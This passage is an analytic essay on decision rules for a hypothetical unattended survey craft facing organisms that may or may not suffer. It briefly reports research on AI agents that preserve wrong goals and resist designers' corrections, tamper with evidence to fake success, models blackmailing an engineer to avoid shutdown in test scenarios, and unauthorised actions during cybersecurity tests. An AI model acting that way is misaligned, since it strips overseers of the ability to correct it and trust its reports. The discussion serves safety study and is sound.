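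In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a sufficiently intelligent system would preserve its goals, because a future self with the same goals is more likely to achieve them. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, tested this argument mathematically. They modelled agents that can rewrite either their goals or the way they choose actions. Whether an agent keeps its goals turns out to depend on how it evaluates the future:

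- A "hedonistic" agent judges each future by the goals it will have at that time. It can get a perfect score by adopting a goal that every outcome satisfies.
- An "ignorant" agent judges the future by its current goals but doesn't foresee that changing itself will change what it does. It is indifferent to such changes, so it may damage itself by accident.
- A "realistic" agent foresees the effects of changing itself and judges them by its current goals. Any changes it makes are harmless by the standard of those goals.

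In their example, a chess-playing agent finds a bug that lets it rewrite its own goal so that every position counts as a win. The hedonistic agent uses the bug and then has no reason to play well. The realistic agent doesn't use it, because it foresees that its future self would win fewer games.

The same reasoning seems to apply to the survey craft's credence. At 0.02, the near site scores −20 and the far site −10, so the best score is −10. If the craft changes its credence to 0.002, the near site scores −2. A craft that judges the future by the settings it will have then would count this change as a gain of 8 units, although nothing about the organisms has changed. A craft that judges by its present credence would foresee that the change would lead it to land at the near site, with an expected loss of 20 instead of 10, so it would leave the credence alone. This is only an analogy, because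 Everitt and colleagues assume that an agent's changes to itself don't affect its beliefs.

The theorem about realistic agents guarantees protection only for what is in the agent's goal. If the craft's goal is to collect data and the bar is an outside restriction on how it does so, removing the bar is an improvement by the craft's own standards. The makers would do better to put the organisms' suffering in the goal. The expected-value rule does this automatically, because it counts possible harm as a loss alongside every other loss. A precautionary designer could instead penalise the craft for harming any being whose recorded credence is above the bar, but the craft could then avoid the penalty by recording lower credences.

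The craft might also keep its goal but tamper with its evidence. Everitt and colleagues note that their chess agent might still alter the chess program to report wins that never happened. Similarly, a craft that had to protect every organism it saw recoil could point its camera elsewhere.

An agent that succeeds in preserving its goals also preserves any mistakes in them. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct a wrongly specified goal. It may also modify itself so that it no longer learns. If the makers wanted the craft to refine the weight it gives to suffering, the craft might treat each refinement as a departure from its present weights and switch the process off.

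Real AI systems can reach convenient conclusions without rewriting anything. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) discusses incidents in which the company's Claude models took unauthorised actions on real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It attributes the incidents to poor operational security, motivated reasoning and the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A survey craft with similar faults might reason its way to a low credence whenever a higher one would interrupt its work.

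### Whether a trained system would hold the rule at all

Everitt and colleagues' proofs are about agents whose goals are specified exactly. Developers of today's AI models instead train them on examples and feedback, and hope they learn the intended principle. The makers of a craft controlled by such a model could intend a threshold of 0.01 and end up with a system that followed no consistent rule in unfamiliar situations.

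*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's research on a similar failure. In fictional test scenarios, Claude models sometimes acted unethically to achieve a goal, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations, but its rate of misbehaviour in the tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When they used examples in which the assistant also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%.

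They got as good a result with far less text by training the model to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas, although those conversations were quite unlike the tests. Training on cases that resembled the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate, broader audit, but the model trained on advice did better there. In another experiment, documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude, combined with stories about AIs behaving well, reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

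This suggests that the craft's makers would probably do better to teach it why a chance of suffering matters and how to weigh it than to rely on training it with thousands of landings near crabs. A craft trained on those landings might learn to avoid crabs and still harm an organism that looked nothing like one. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge, though, that their tests cover a limited range of situations and can't rule out harmful behaviour in others.

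They think the original failures happened because a model falls back on habits it learned earlier from a huge body of text where safety training leaves gaps. The misbehaviour was more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if the model had partly stopped playing the character it was trained to play. This is also worrying for a craft far from home, because it might fall back on ordinary human writing about small creatures, which includes plenty of advice on killing pests.

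A model's earlier training can also determine which principle it learns from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended values before the usual alignment training. Models given different documents could then learn different values from identical alignment training. Similarly, two craft could both learn to spare a million organisms at a credence of 0.02, one because it multiplies the credence by the number of organisms and the other because its threshold is 0.001. To tell them apart, the makers would have to include cases where the two rules give different answers, such as the site with only 1,000 organisms.

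The makers could also ask a model to explain its choices, but the explanation may not reveal how the model made them. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey's team at Anthropic studies what happens inside models, partly to anticipate how training will shape their behaviour. A craft's makers would need such evidence from inside the model because they can't watch the craft after launch.

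Training is especially likely to go wrong when nobody can check the answers. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* attributes much of current models' bad behaviour to poor training rewards on tasks that are hard to check, and argues that character training has not overcome this in practice. Few tasks are harder to check than judging whether a strange organism can suffer, so a model might learn to give whichever answers its graders found convincing.

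The evidence is more encouraging for failures that researchers can measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods substantially reduced those problems and also worked on a test that the agents had not trained against. But the agents could measure their progress because each problem already had public benchmarks.

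Makers could build a benchmark for part of the craft's task. They could give the model a credence, the number of organisms, the harm to each and the cost of avoiding it, then check whether it chose the site that the intended rule requires. They could include strange organisms and misleading descriptions to see whether the model still followed the rule. But they couldn't test whether 0.02 was the right credence, because that would require an answer key listing which organisms can suffer, and nobody has one.

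## Investigating before acting

Nobody can tell the craft whether the organisms can suffer, but it may have time to study them before it chooses a site. It could watch whether they guard an injury, for instance, or give up food to avoid heat. The study would use time and power, and it might hurt the organisms. Precaution and expected value give the craft different reasons to start and to stop such a study.

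### A duty or a purchase

In Birch's framework, calling a poorly understood being an investigation priority creates a duty to study it. He thinks we should improve the evidence "as a matter of urgency". To pay for some of the work, he proposes requiring a licence for companies that want to farm animals for which no welfare regulations exist, such as insects. To get one, a company would have to sign up to a code of good practice and, where necessary, fund the research it is based on.

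In *When Should We Protect AI?*, Mikeda (2026) proposes a similar duty even when the evidence is very weak. The framework grades AI systems on five dimensions, including consciousness and valence, and assigns heavier obligations as the evidence gets stronger. A basic language model would not require ethical review, but its developers would still have to document it and research its welfare.

A duty to investigate doesn't specify how much investigation an agent should do. Under the expected-value rule, an agent should investigate if the expected benefits outweigh the downsides, including the time and resources used. Information has value under this rule only if it could change what the agent does, whereas an agent that dislikes unknown probabilities might give up resources just to learn one.

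### What an answer is worth

The value of information is the expected result of deciding with it minus the expected result of deciding without it. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the example of Jonny, who can reserve a beach stall for $10. He will make $50 selling ice cream if it is sunny and nothing if it rains, and he thinks the two are equally likely. Without a forecast he should reserve the stall, for an expected profit of $15. With a perfect forecast he would reserve it only for a sunny day, for an expected profit of $20. The forecast is therefore worth $5 to him.

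The craft can do the same calculation with losses. Without more information, its best choice is the far site, which loses 10 units. If it knew whether the organisms were sentient, it would go to the far site only if they were, which has a probability of 0.02. Its expected loss would then be 0.02 × 10, or 0.2 units, so perfect information is worth 10 − 0.2, or 9.8 units. As *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* explains, the value of perfect information is an upper limit on the value of any research. The craft can therefore reject a study that would lose more than 9.8 units without estimating the study's accuracy.

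Real tests are sometimes wrong. Suppose the craft's test flags 80% of sentient beings and 10% of non-sentient ones. With a starting credence of 0.02 that the organisms are sentient, the chance of a flag is 0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.1, or 0.114. If the test flags them, the credence rises to 0.016 ÷ 0.114, or about 0.14. If it doesn't flag them, the credence falls to 0.004 ÷ 0.886, or about 0.0045. The break-even credence of 0.01 lies between these two values, so the craft should go to the far site after a flag and the near site otherwise.

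| Case | Probability | Site | Loss | Probability × loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentient and flagged | 0.016 | Far | 10 | 0.16 |
| Sentient but missed | 0.004 | Near | 1,000 | 4.00 |
| Not sentient but flagged | 0.098 | Far | 10 | 0.98 |
| Not sentient and cleared | 0.882 | Near | 0 | 0 |

The test reduces the expected loss by 4.86 units, to 5.14, so the craft should run it if doing so causes a loss of less than 4.86 units. Most of the remaining loss comes from the 0.4% chance that the organisms are sentient and the test misses them.

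A weaker test can be worth nothing. If it flagged only half of sentient beings, a negative result would lower the credence to 0.011, which is still above break-even, so the craft would go to the far site either way. MacAskill and colleagues find the same pattern in an example where a foundation is choosing between malaria prevention and better conditions for caged hens. Its leader is 99% sure that the hens' conditions have no moral value. She should pay up to $3.7 million to know for certain before she gives away $10 million. If she thinks the weight of philosophical argument favors the right answer 90% of the time, studying it is worth $2.3 million. At 75% it is worth about $300,000, and at 70% it is worth nothing, because she would fund malaria prevention whatever she read.

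A craft with a bare threshold gets a different benefit from the same test, depending on where its makers put the bar.

| Rule | Without test | If flagged | If cleared | Expected loss without test | Expected loss with test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected value | Far | Far | Near | 10 | 5.14 |
| Bare bar of 0.05 | Near | Far | Near | 20 | 5.14 |
| Bare bar of 0.001 | Far | Far | Far | 10 | 10 |

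The craft with the high bar gains most from investigating, but a bare threshold doesn't require it to investigate a being below the bar any further. It needs a separate duty to investigate, such as the one Birch attaches to investigation priorities. The craft with the low bar gains nothing, because even a clear result leaves the credence above 0.001. A citizens' panel might decide after that result that 10 units was now too much to give up.

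The expected-value craft can also go wrong, because a credence that is too low makes it undervalue the research that could correct that credence. Suppose its credence is 0.002 when the evidence supports 0.02. It would value the test at only about 0.59 units, so it would not give up 1 unit to run it. At the credence the evidence supports, testing would cut its expected loss from 20 units to 5.14.

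### Keeping an option open

Research is worth more when one of the choices is permanent. In 1974, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and a separate paper by the economist Claude Henry analysed decisions such as whether to develop a wild area. We can't restore the area after developing it, even if we learn that it was more valuable than we thought, but if we preserve it now, we can still develop it next year. Comparing the two options' average benefits leaves out this difference.

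Suppose landing at the near site permanently destroys the organisms' habitat, and the craft's credence is 0.008 instead of 0.02. If it must choose at once, it lands at the near site, because the expected loss there is 8 units and the loss at the far site is 10. Now suppose it can also stay in orbit for a week, losing 1 unit, and run the test from there.

| Choice | Expected loss |
| --- | --- |
| Land at the near site now | 8 |
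| Go to the far site now | 10 |
| Wait a week, then choose without testing | 9 |
| Wait a week, test, then choose | 3.66 |

In the last row, the craft loses 1 unit by waiting. It also has a 0.1056 chance of seeing a flag and losing 10 units at the far site, which adds 1.06 to the expected loss, and a 0.0016 chance of missing sentient organisms, which adds another 1.6. Waiting is easily the best choice, although a craft that compared only the two sites would have landed.

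Economists measure the benefit in two ways. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, explains that the measure from Arrow, Fisher and Henry is the value of learning, given that one preserves for now. In the example, that is 9 − 3.66, or 5.34 units. A later measure from Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck subtracts what one loses by waiting, which gives 8 − 3.66, or 4.34 units. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows that the value of learning can't be negative, because an agent that picks the best act in each case does at least as well on average as one that picks a single act for every case. This holds whether or not the agent is averse to risk.

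The argument is weaker when the agent can stop the harm. Suppose only a tenth of the harm happens in the first week and the craft can leave afterwards. The craft could then land at once, test the organisms there, and move to the far site if the test flagged them. Its expected loss would be about 3.3 units, slightly less than if it waited in orbit. Reversibility is a matter of degree, as *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out. Leaving would prevent further suffering, but it wouldn't undo any suffering from the first week.

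Delay can also be harmful. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* uses the example of climate policy, where waiting for better science avoids irreversible spending but allows irreversible warming. Crabs were in a similar position during the twelve years when governments treated the evidence as too tentative. Lawmakers could have repealed a law protecting crabs, but they couldn't undo the deaths of those already boiled.

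Waiting sometimes also closes off a better option. Birch proposes that, once there is a humane way to hasten death later, doctors should normally not withdraw life support within days of a brain injury, before the patient's condition has stabilised. At present, families who wait may find that the remaining option is to withdraw food and water.

The OECD chapter warns against treating the value of keeping options open as an extra benefit. That value is the gain from planning properly, so if the craft already compares waiting with acting, its makers would count the gain twice by adding a bonus to the score of any act that preserves the organisms. The gain may also matter less than getting the other numbers right. In a study of Costa Rican forests described in the chapter, uncertainty justified more conservation, but ordinary questions about what the forests were worth mattered much more.

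### Tests that hurt, and doubts that remain

The hermit crab experiments that strengthened the case for protecting crabs used electric shocks. If the craft's test would cause sentient organisms a total of *T* units of suffering, it adds 0.02 × *T* to the expected loss. The test is worth 4.86 units, so the expected-value rule permits it as long as *T* is below 243, which is almost a quarter of the harm the craft is trying to avoid.

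Birch would require a further check on such a test. For neural organoids (pieces of brain tissue grown in a laboratory), he proposes that any research on a sentience candidate should undergo ethical review and a harm-benefit analysis, as animal research does. An unattended craft has no review board to do this. The proposal also covers only candidates, so as worded it doesn't protect an organoid that is merely an investigation priority, even though Birch most wants research on that category.

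The value of research also depends on which doubt it can reduce. Suppose again that the credence of 0.02 combines a 20% chance that the right theory allows such organisms to be sentient with a 10% chance that they meet its requirements. If the craft follows McClelland and studies only questions that ordinary science can answer, it may find out whether the organisms meet the requirements, but it won't learn which theory is right. If they don't meet them, the craft can safely use the near site. If they do, its credence rises to 0.2 and it goes to the far site. Its expected loss is 0.1 × 10, or 1 unit. This answer alone is therefore worth 9 units, compared with 9.8 for complete knowledge.

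That result depends on where the doubt lies. If the craft already knew that the organisms met the requirements, and its credence was 0.02 only because it doubted the theories, neither delay nor further study of their bodies and behaviour would help. It would have to act on the credence it had. *AI Wellbeing* proposes "extreme caution" under uncertainty that may be permanent, but an agent that can't learn more still needs one of the two rules to decide how much to give up for caution.

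### When to stop

High stakes can justify a very long investigation. MacAskill and colleagues describe Sophie, who could either become a lawyer and support her family or work for a charity that saves lives abroad, and who isn't sure how much more her family should count than strangers. On their invented numbers, she should be willing to give up more than sixteen years of a forty-year career to get a perfect answer. They add that she might learn most of what she needs in a few years, and that further study might then not be worthwhile.

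Birch's second principle rules out endless delay but sets no deadline. Campaigners can press a stalling government to act, but nobody can press the craft, so its makers would have to give it a time limit, a research budget and a default for when either runs out. The default could be Birch's 2017 presumption in favour of protection. Birch was later reluctant to guess at precautions for poorly understood beings, but the craft could still choose the far site, because it doesn't need to know what the organisms like to leave them alone.

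An expected-value agent can work out when to stop investigating. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives the rule that a firm should commit to an investment it can't undo only when deferring it costs more than the firm expects to gain by waiting.

Suppose each run of the craft's test uses up 1 unit of value, and its errors are independent from one run to the next. The first run is worth 4.86 units. If it indicates that the organisms can't suffer, a second run is worth about 2.6. If the second run gives the same result, the credence that they can suffer is about 0.001 and even perfect knowledge would be worth slightly less than 1 unit, so the craft should stop testing and use the near site.

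If the first run flags the organisms, the craft should consider further tests together, because valuing them one at a time would make it stop too early. One clear result would lower the credence only from 0.14 to 0.035, which is still above break-even, so a single further run looks worthless. But three clear results would lower it to about 0.002. Running up to three more tests, and leaving for the far site if any of them flags the organisms, has an expected loss of about 7.3 units, including the tests, compared with 10 for leaving immediately.

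These calculations require the makers to know how reliable the test is, which they can't check without beings already known to be sentient or not. If the test detects only half of sentient beings but the craft relies on the 80% figure, a single test raises its expected loss from 10 units to 11.08, before counting the resources the test uses. The craft would do better not to test at all, and nothing that happens after it lands would reveal the mistake. Repeated tests wouldn't necessarily reveal it either, since a reflex that causes a wrong result once may cause it every time.

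The makers must also decide how heavily the craft should weigh delay. If it counts neither delay nor testing as a loss, another series of tests will always seem worth running as long as some sequence of results could change its decision. It could stay in orbit until its power failed without ever choosing a site.

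## Rules that combine protection with weighing

The makers of the survey craft can combine rules by using precaution for some questions and expected value for others, ranking one aim above the rest, or giving each of several moral views a vote. Each combination fixes a fault that one of the rules has on its own, but adds a setting that the makers have to get right before launch.

### Precaution for basic protections

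Shriver (2020), in *The Role of Neuroscience in Precise, Precautionary, and Probabilistic Accounts of Sentience*, argues that precaution should set basic protections, such as a ban on boiling lobsters alive. It should also apply wherever ignoring a sentient animal risks great harm and protecting a non-sentient one risks little. Where the possible harms on each side are closer in size, the probability of sentience should guide the choice.

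The fire with four groups of animals shows why both protection and weighing are needed. If a precautionary test gave equal weight to every animal that passed it, the firefighters would have to save 100 chickens over 99 cows, even if the cows met ten criteria for sentience and the chickens only one. Shriver's illustrative credences in sentience are 0.95 for cows, 0.8 for chickens, 0.6 for fish and 0.1 for ants. If all the animals can feel equally intensely, multiplying these credences by the number of animals in each group favours saving the fifty fish.

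The survey craft would first have to decide which kind of choice it faces. The possible harm at the near site is a hundred times the loss at the far site. That looks lopsided enough for precaution, so the craft goes to the far site, as it would under expected value. With 100,000 organisms, the possible harm is only ten times the loss, and the craft goes to the far site only if that still counts as lopsided. The makers would have to pick the ratio at which precaution takes over. If they chose badly, the craft would misclassify every similar case, whereas a government that chose badly could make an exception.

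Basic protections can also rest on tests that later research undermines. Scientists have often suggested that if an opioid changes how an animal responds to harm, the animal was probably in pain. But some opioid receptors lie outside the brain, so the drug can dampen a reflex without any change in the brain. Shriver concludes that even a precautionary test shouldn't accept just any response to opioids as evidence of pain, but a craft launched with the old test would continue to do so.

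### Duties that change by level

In Mikeda's framework for AI systems, crossing a threshold brings a new kind of duty, and within each level a system's welfare gets more weight as the evidence grows. For valence, for example, developers at the first threshold must avoid triggering aversive signals needlessly. At the second, they must monitor the system's welfare and minimise its aversive states. At the third, they need a strong justification for any use that compromises its welfare.

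Suppose the makers of the craft adapt this to organisms and set the three thresholds at credences of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. At a credence of 0.02, the craft must actively minimise the organisms' suffering. If it uses its credence as the weight, it compares 20 units with 10 and goes to the far site.

At a credence of 0.009, with ten million organisms, the expected harm is 90 units. But the first level forbids only gratuitous harm, and the craft might not count harm done for a survey as gratuitous. It would then use the near site, whatever weight it gave the organisms. The levels would then cause the same neglect as a bare threshold, unless the makers let high enough stakes trigger a stricter duty.

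Mikeda also offers two ways to combine evidence from different dimensions. One is nested, so a system can't reach the higher stages without evidence of consciousness. The other counts how many dimensions have crossed which thresholds. For example, the planning and tool use of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, bring it close to the second threshold for agency, but the evidence that it is conscious is weak. If it crossed that agency threshold, it would move up a stage under the counting method but not under the nested one.

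The same could happen with the organisms. If they nursed their wounds and gave up food to avoid heat, they might score highly on valence, even if the craft found nothing it recognised as a sign of consciousness. Counting could then put them in the top stage, but the nested method would leave them below the first stage. Mikeda suggests the nested method for systems whose workings people can inspect and counting for those they can't, so its advice would favour counting here.

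Mikeda calls the threshold placements provisional and wants expert panels and public deliberation to test them. Developers should also reassess a system as it changes, because several small updates can together move it past a threshold. An unattended craft would keep the provisional thresholds for its whole working life.

### Catastrophe before everything else

A stricter combination puts preventing catastrophe ahead of every ordinary gain. Steel and Bartha (2023), in *Trade‐offs and the precautionary principle*, develop a version based on lexical utility, which works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only when the first letters match. Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, sets out the simplest form of the rule. Each outcome gets two scores. The first is −1 if the outcome is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't, and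 the second measures ordinary gains and losses. The agent picks the option with the lowest probability of catastrophe and uses the second score only to break ties.

If the makers count 1,000 units of harm as a catastrophe, the near site has a 0.02 chance of catastrophe and the far site has none, so the craft goes to the far site. It would also go there if the credence were one in a billion, or if going there meant losing 999 units. This resembles fanaticism, but it can arise without enormous numbers.

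Stefánsson criticises the rule but grants that an agent that can't estimate probabilities precisely may do better with it than by attempting an expected-value calculation. If the craft could narrow its credence only to between 0.005 and 0.08, it could still use the rule to choose a site.

A tiny difference in possible harm can reverse the decision at the line between a bad outcome and a catastrophic one. Suppose using the far site means losing 500 units. With 999,999 organisms, the possible harm falls just short of 1,000 units, so the craft multiplies as usual and uses the near site. With one more organism, it switches to the far site and gives up the 500 units. In Stefánsson's example, a government is about to decide against a lockdown when its least trustworthy health adviser predicts one more patient in intensive care than the others do. If that patient takes the total over the line, no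 economic gain can justify staying open.

The makers could leave the line vague to avoid extreme jumps, where one extra organism turns a bad outcome into a catastrophe. But in a long row of sites, each with one more organism and slightly better data than the last, each site would look better than the one before it. Yet the first would be better than the last, because the harm at the last is clearly catastrophic. A craft that compared the sites in pairs could cycle through them without settling on one. If its makers forbade it to choose in unclear cases, it might have no permitted option. Stefánsson argues that the rule must lead to at least one of extreme jumps, cycles or paralysis.

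Exact ties are also rare. If one site had a 0.02 chance of catastrophe and another had a 0.019999 chance, the craft would choose the second, however much more data the first offered. Steel and Bartha show how their model can recommend dividing resources between preventing disasters and other concerns, but a craft that must choose one of two sites can't divide its choice this way.

### When two catastrophes conflict

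Suppose poorer data from the far site would create a 0.01 chance that a waterborne disease wipes out the human settlement. The craft now risks a catastrophe wherever it lands. If the catastrophes are equally bad, Steel and Bartha's rule, as Stefánsson describes it, is to minimise the expected number of them. The expected number is 0.02 at the near site and 0.01 at the far site, so the craft lands at the far site.

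The makers might not consider the two possible catastrophes equally bad. *Reasonable precaution or unjust discrimination?* (Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne, 2023) extends the model to such conflicts. Its main example is whether to bar men who have sex with men from giving blood, where the possible catastrophes are infecting a patient with HIV and discriminating against the donors. In the example, Anna ranks infection as worse and keeps the ban, while Bob ranks discrimination as worse and lifts it. Carmen thinks the two are comparable and weighs them against each other.

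| How the makers rank the catastrophes | Site |
| --- | --- |
| Organisms' suffering first | Far |
| Settlers' deaths first | Near |
| Both together, with the settlers' deaths less than twice as bad | Far |
| Both together, with the settlers' deaths more than twice as bad | Near |

Under a strict ranking, the lower-ranked catastrophe has almost no influence on the decision. If protecting the settlers ranked first, the craft would land among the organisms to avoid a one-in-a-million risk to the settlers, even if the organisms were certainly able to suffer.

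Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne leave the ranking to the decision-maker, and people can change theirs. They suggest that the French government moved from Anna's position to Carmen's, and perhaps to Bob's, as it gradually admitted these donors after first banning them, but a craft launched during the ban with Anna's ranking would still have it.

### A limit on the chance of serious harm

The makers could keep the expected-value rule but forbid any option whose chance of serious harm exceeds a limit. The craft would then choose the best of the remaining options. Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne describe a similar rule, in which a person weighs everything on one scale while the probability of extra infections stays below a threshold, and gives priority to avoiding catastrophes once it rises above that threshold.

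In the table, serious harm means at least 1,000 units and the limit is 0.01.

| Harm if sentient | Credence | Loss at far site | Expected value alone | Catastrophe first | Expected value with limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 10 | Far | Far | Far |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 500 | Near | Far | Far |
| 1,000 | 0.005 | 10 | Near | Far | Near |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005 | 10 | Far | Far | Far |

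In the last row, the limit works better than a bare threshold of 0.01 because the craft still counts the organisms' expected suffering. Under the threshold, it would ignore them because the credence that they can suffer is too low.

In the second row, the craft gives up 500 units to avoid an expected harm of 20, and under the limit on risk it would have to do the same if the loss were a million. A cap on losses would prevent this, but the cap and the limit can conflict. With a cap of 15 units, the near site would exceed the limit and the far site would exceed the cap, so the craft would have no permitted option. The makers would need a fallback for this situation and for cases like the settlement's, where both sites could exceed the limit.

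Nor does the limit prevent fanaticism. Below it the craft still multiplies, so the 10<sup>15</sup> microbes would again send it to the far site.

The limit also makes the decision sensitive to small errors in credences near it. Before scientists first ran the Large Hadron Collider in 2008, a few critics warned that it might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. Stefánsson considers a lexical rule that ignores catastrophic risks below a cut-off. Under this rule, one more dissenting professor could push the estimated risk over the cut-off, and the scientists would have to abandon the experiment whatever its benefits. Similarly, if using the far site meant losing 500 units, the craft would use the near site at a credence of 0.0099 and avoid it at 0.0101. Nobody could measure a difference that small, but an error of that size could waste 500 units at every stop.

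If the limit applies to each landing separately, small risks can still add up, as they do under a bare threshold. With 100 independent kinds of organism at a credence of 0.009 each, the chance of serious harm would be about 0.6.

### A parliament of moral views

The combinations so far assume one answer to the moral question of how much a possible sufferer counts, but the makers may be unsure of that answer too. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) proposes acting as if each moral view had delegates in an internal parliament, in proportion to one's credence in the view. The delegates can trade votes and suggest compromises before voting. Each option then has a chance of winning equal to its share of the votes, so a majority doesn't always get its way.

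Newberry and Ord compare simpler methods using Kira, who is choosing her dinner. She gives 40% credence to a view on which only human welfare matters, 30% to one that adds vertebrates, 10% to one that includes all animals, and 20% to one that forbids eating pork. If she followed her most probable view, she would order pork pie. If she chose the dish most likely to be permissible, she would order linguine with clams. A third method, maximising expected choiceworthiness, weights each view's score for an option by her credence in that view. Using this method, she would probably order lentil curry, because the animals have more at stake than she does. But the method needs a common scale for the views, and a very improbable view can outweigh the others if the stakes are extreme on that view.

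Suppose the craft's makers have 60% credence in a view on which the organisms' expected suffering counts and 40% in a view on which only human losses count. If the delegates can't agree, the craft goes to the far site with probability 0.6 and the near site with probability 0.4. They could instead agree on the slow landing, which gives up 2 units and halves the harm.

| Option | Expected loss, counting organisms | Expected loss, counting only humans |
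| --- | --- | --- |
| Near site | 20 | 0 |
| Slow landing at near site | 12 | 2 |
| Far site | 10 | 10 |
| Vote without a deal | 14 | 6 |

Both sides do better with the slow landing than with the vote, so they should agree to it. They could also trade across stops. The delegates who count only humans could accept the far site at stops where organisms are most numerous, in return for the near site at stops where there are fewer. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, by Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, discusses a related practice in which philanthropists divide donations among charities in proportion to their credence in the theories that recommend them.

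In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) replace the vote with a formula from economics. The agent works out how much better each option is than a failure to agree, according to each view. For each option, it raises each of these gains to the power of its credence in that view and multiplies the results. It then chooses the option or lottery with the highest product. If there are only two options and each view's gains are measured from its worst option, the formula selects a lottery weighted by credence, so the craft would again have a 0.6 chance of going to the far site.

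The result depends on what "failure to agree" means. Real negotiators can walk away, but Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that there is no obvious equivalent for moral views. With the slow landing available, the craft could end up at either site.

| What happens without agreement | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Each view gets its worst option | Slow landing |
| The craft holds a lottery by credence | Slow landing |
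| The craft uses the near site | Near site |
| The craft uses the far site | Far site |

In the last two rows, any change from the default would be worse according to one of the views, which is enough to block it. The makers would therefore have to choose the default as carefully as they would for a craft that is averse to making no difference.

A precautionary view may not fit into the negotiation. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt assume that every view uses expected utility to deal with uncertain facts, and they don't know how to include views that don't. A delegate who protects any being above a fixed threshold could still vote in Newberry and Ord's parliament. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is worse than at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness.

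Either way, the seats would reflect the makers' moral beliefs at launch. If the makers later became convinced that the organisms' suffering mattered, they couldn't reallocate the seats.

### Trolleys on a grid

Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, trained simple agents to act on more than one moral theory, whereas reinforcement learning normally trains an agent to collect a single kind of reward. A utilitarian theory counted everyone harmed, and a deontological theory counted only harm the agent caused. The agents moved around small grids based on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless someone intervenes.

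Ordinary training can teach an agent to maximise expected choiceworthiness, but a theory whose scores happen to be in smaller units has bigger numbers and so gets too much influence. Ecoffet and Lehman therefore tested two kinds of voting that don't require a common scale.

In "Nash voting", each theory has a budget of votes for or against actions and a learned strategy for spending it. In the classic trolley problem, the agent could switch the trolley to a track with one person on it. Both theories spent their whole budgets, so the theory with the higher credence always won, however many people were on the other track. When the agents faced two trolley problems in a row and didn't know the stakes of the second, the theories sometimes saved votes, and the stakes began to affect the decision.

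A harder task added a compromise option. The agent could do nothing, push a large man in front of the trolley, or switch the trolley to a track with two people. Pushing was best under the utilitarian theory and doing nothing was best under the deontological theory, but switching was acceptable under both. Apart from minor glitches, Nash voting never chose to switch. When Ecoffet and Lehman trained the theories without information about which opponent they faced, Nash voting occasionally chose the compromise, but the training was often unstable.

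"Variance voting" removes the strategic element by rescaling each theory's scores so that they vary by the same amount on average, then adding them up in proportion to credence. It responded to the stakes and found the compromise, but it failed when the agent could also trigger a "doomsday" that harmed a great many people. Neither theory ever ranked doomsday first, but adding it often changed the agent's choice from switching the trolley to doing nothing, because more of the utilitarian theory's influence went to opposing doomsday.

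In a single decision with ten people on the track and no doomsday option, the agent switches the trolley if its credence in the utilitarian theory is above 0.5. Adding doomsday, which the paper scores at −300 on the utilitarian theory and −10 on the deontological one, raises that threshold to about 0.77. A craft that voted this way might choose differently between the near and far sites because its options included a third site that neither view would pick.

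These experiments tested how to combine moral theories, not how to treat beings that may feel nothing, because everyone on the tracks certainly mattered. The designer also set the credences. Ecoffet and Lehman show how to train an agent under many credences, so that a designer can change them later without retraining. That would help only if someone could still reach the agent, or if the agent could revise its own credences, which they leave to future research.

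### Attentiveness instead of a formula

Knutsson and Munthe start from character instead of a decision procedure. In *A Virtue of Precaution Regarding the Moral Status of Animals*, they argue that if there are good scientific reasons to think an animal may suffer, a decent person will be disposed to notice it and consider its possible interests. They leave open whether such a person would stop walking in the forest for fear of stepping on insects, but they say the insects would be on the person's "moral radar".

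This demand is weaker than a rule about actions, so a person can meet it even when such rules are hard to apply. For example, a person can be attentive to the insects in a field without knowing whether sparing them would increase their numbers and cause more suffering overall. Knutsson and Munthe think that several ethical traditions could support this trait, including the Aristotelian one, in which caution lies between rashness and excessive caution. They present it as a complement to rules about actions and admit that it gives less specific guidance.

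For a machine, attentiveness could mean reliably noticing possible sufferers and including them in its decisions. This would fill a gap in all five combinations, which apply only after something has identified the organisms as possible sufferers. If the craft's software recorded the organisms as surface cover, it would never assign them a credence, and no threshold, limit or vote would protect them. Anthropic found that training in ethical advice improved behaviour in quite different situations, which gives some hope that developers could train a broad disposition like this.

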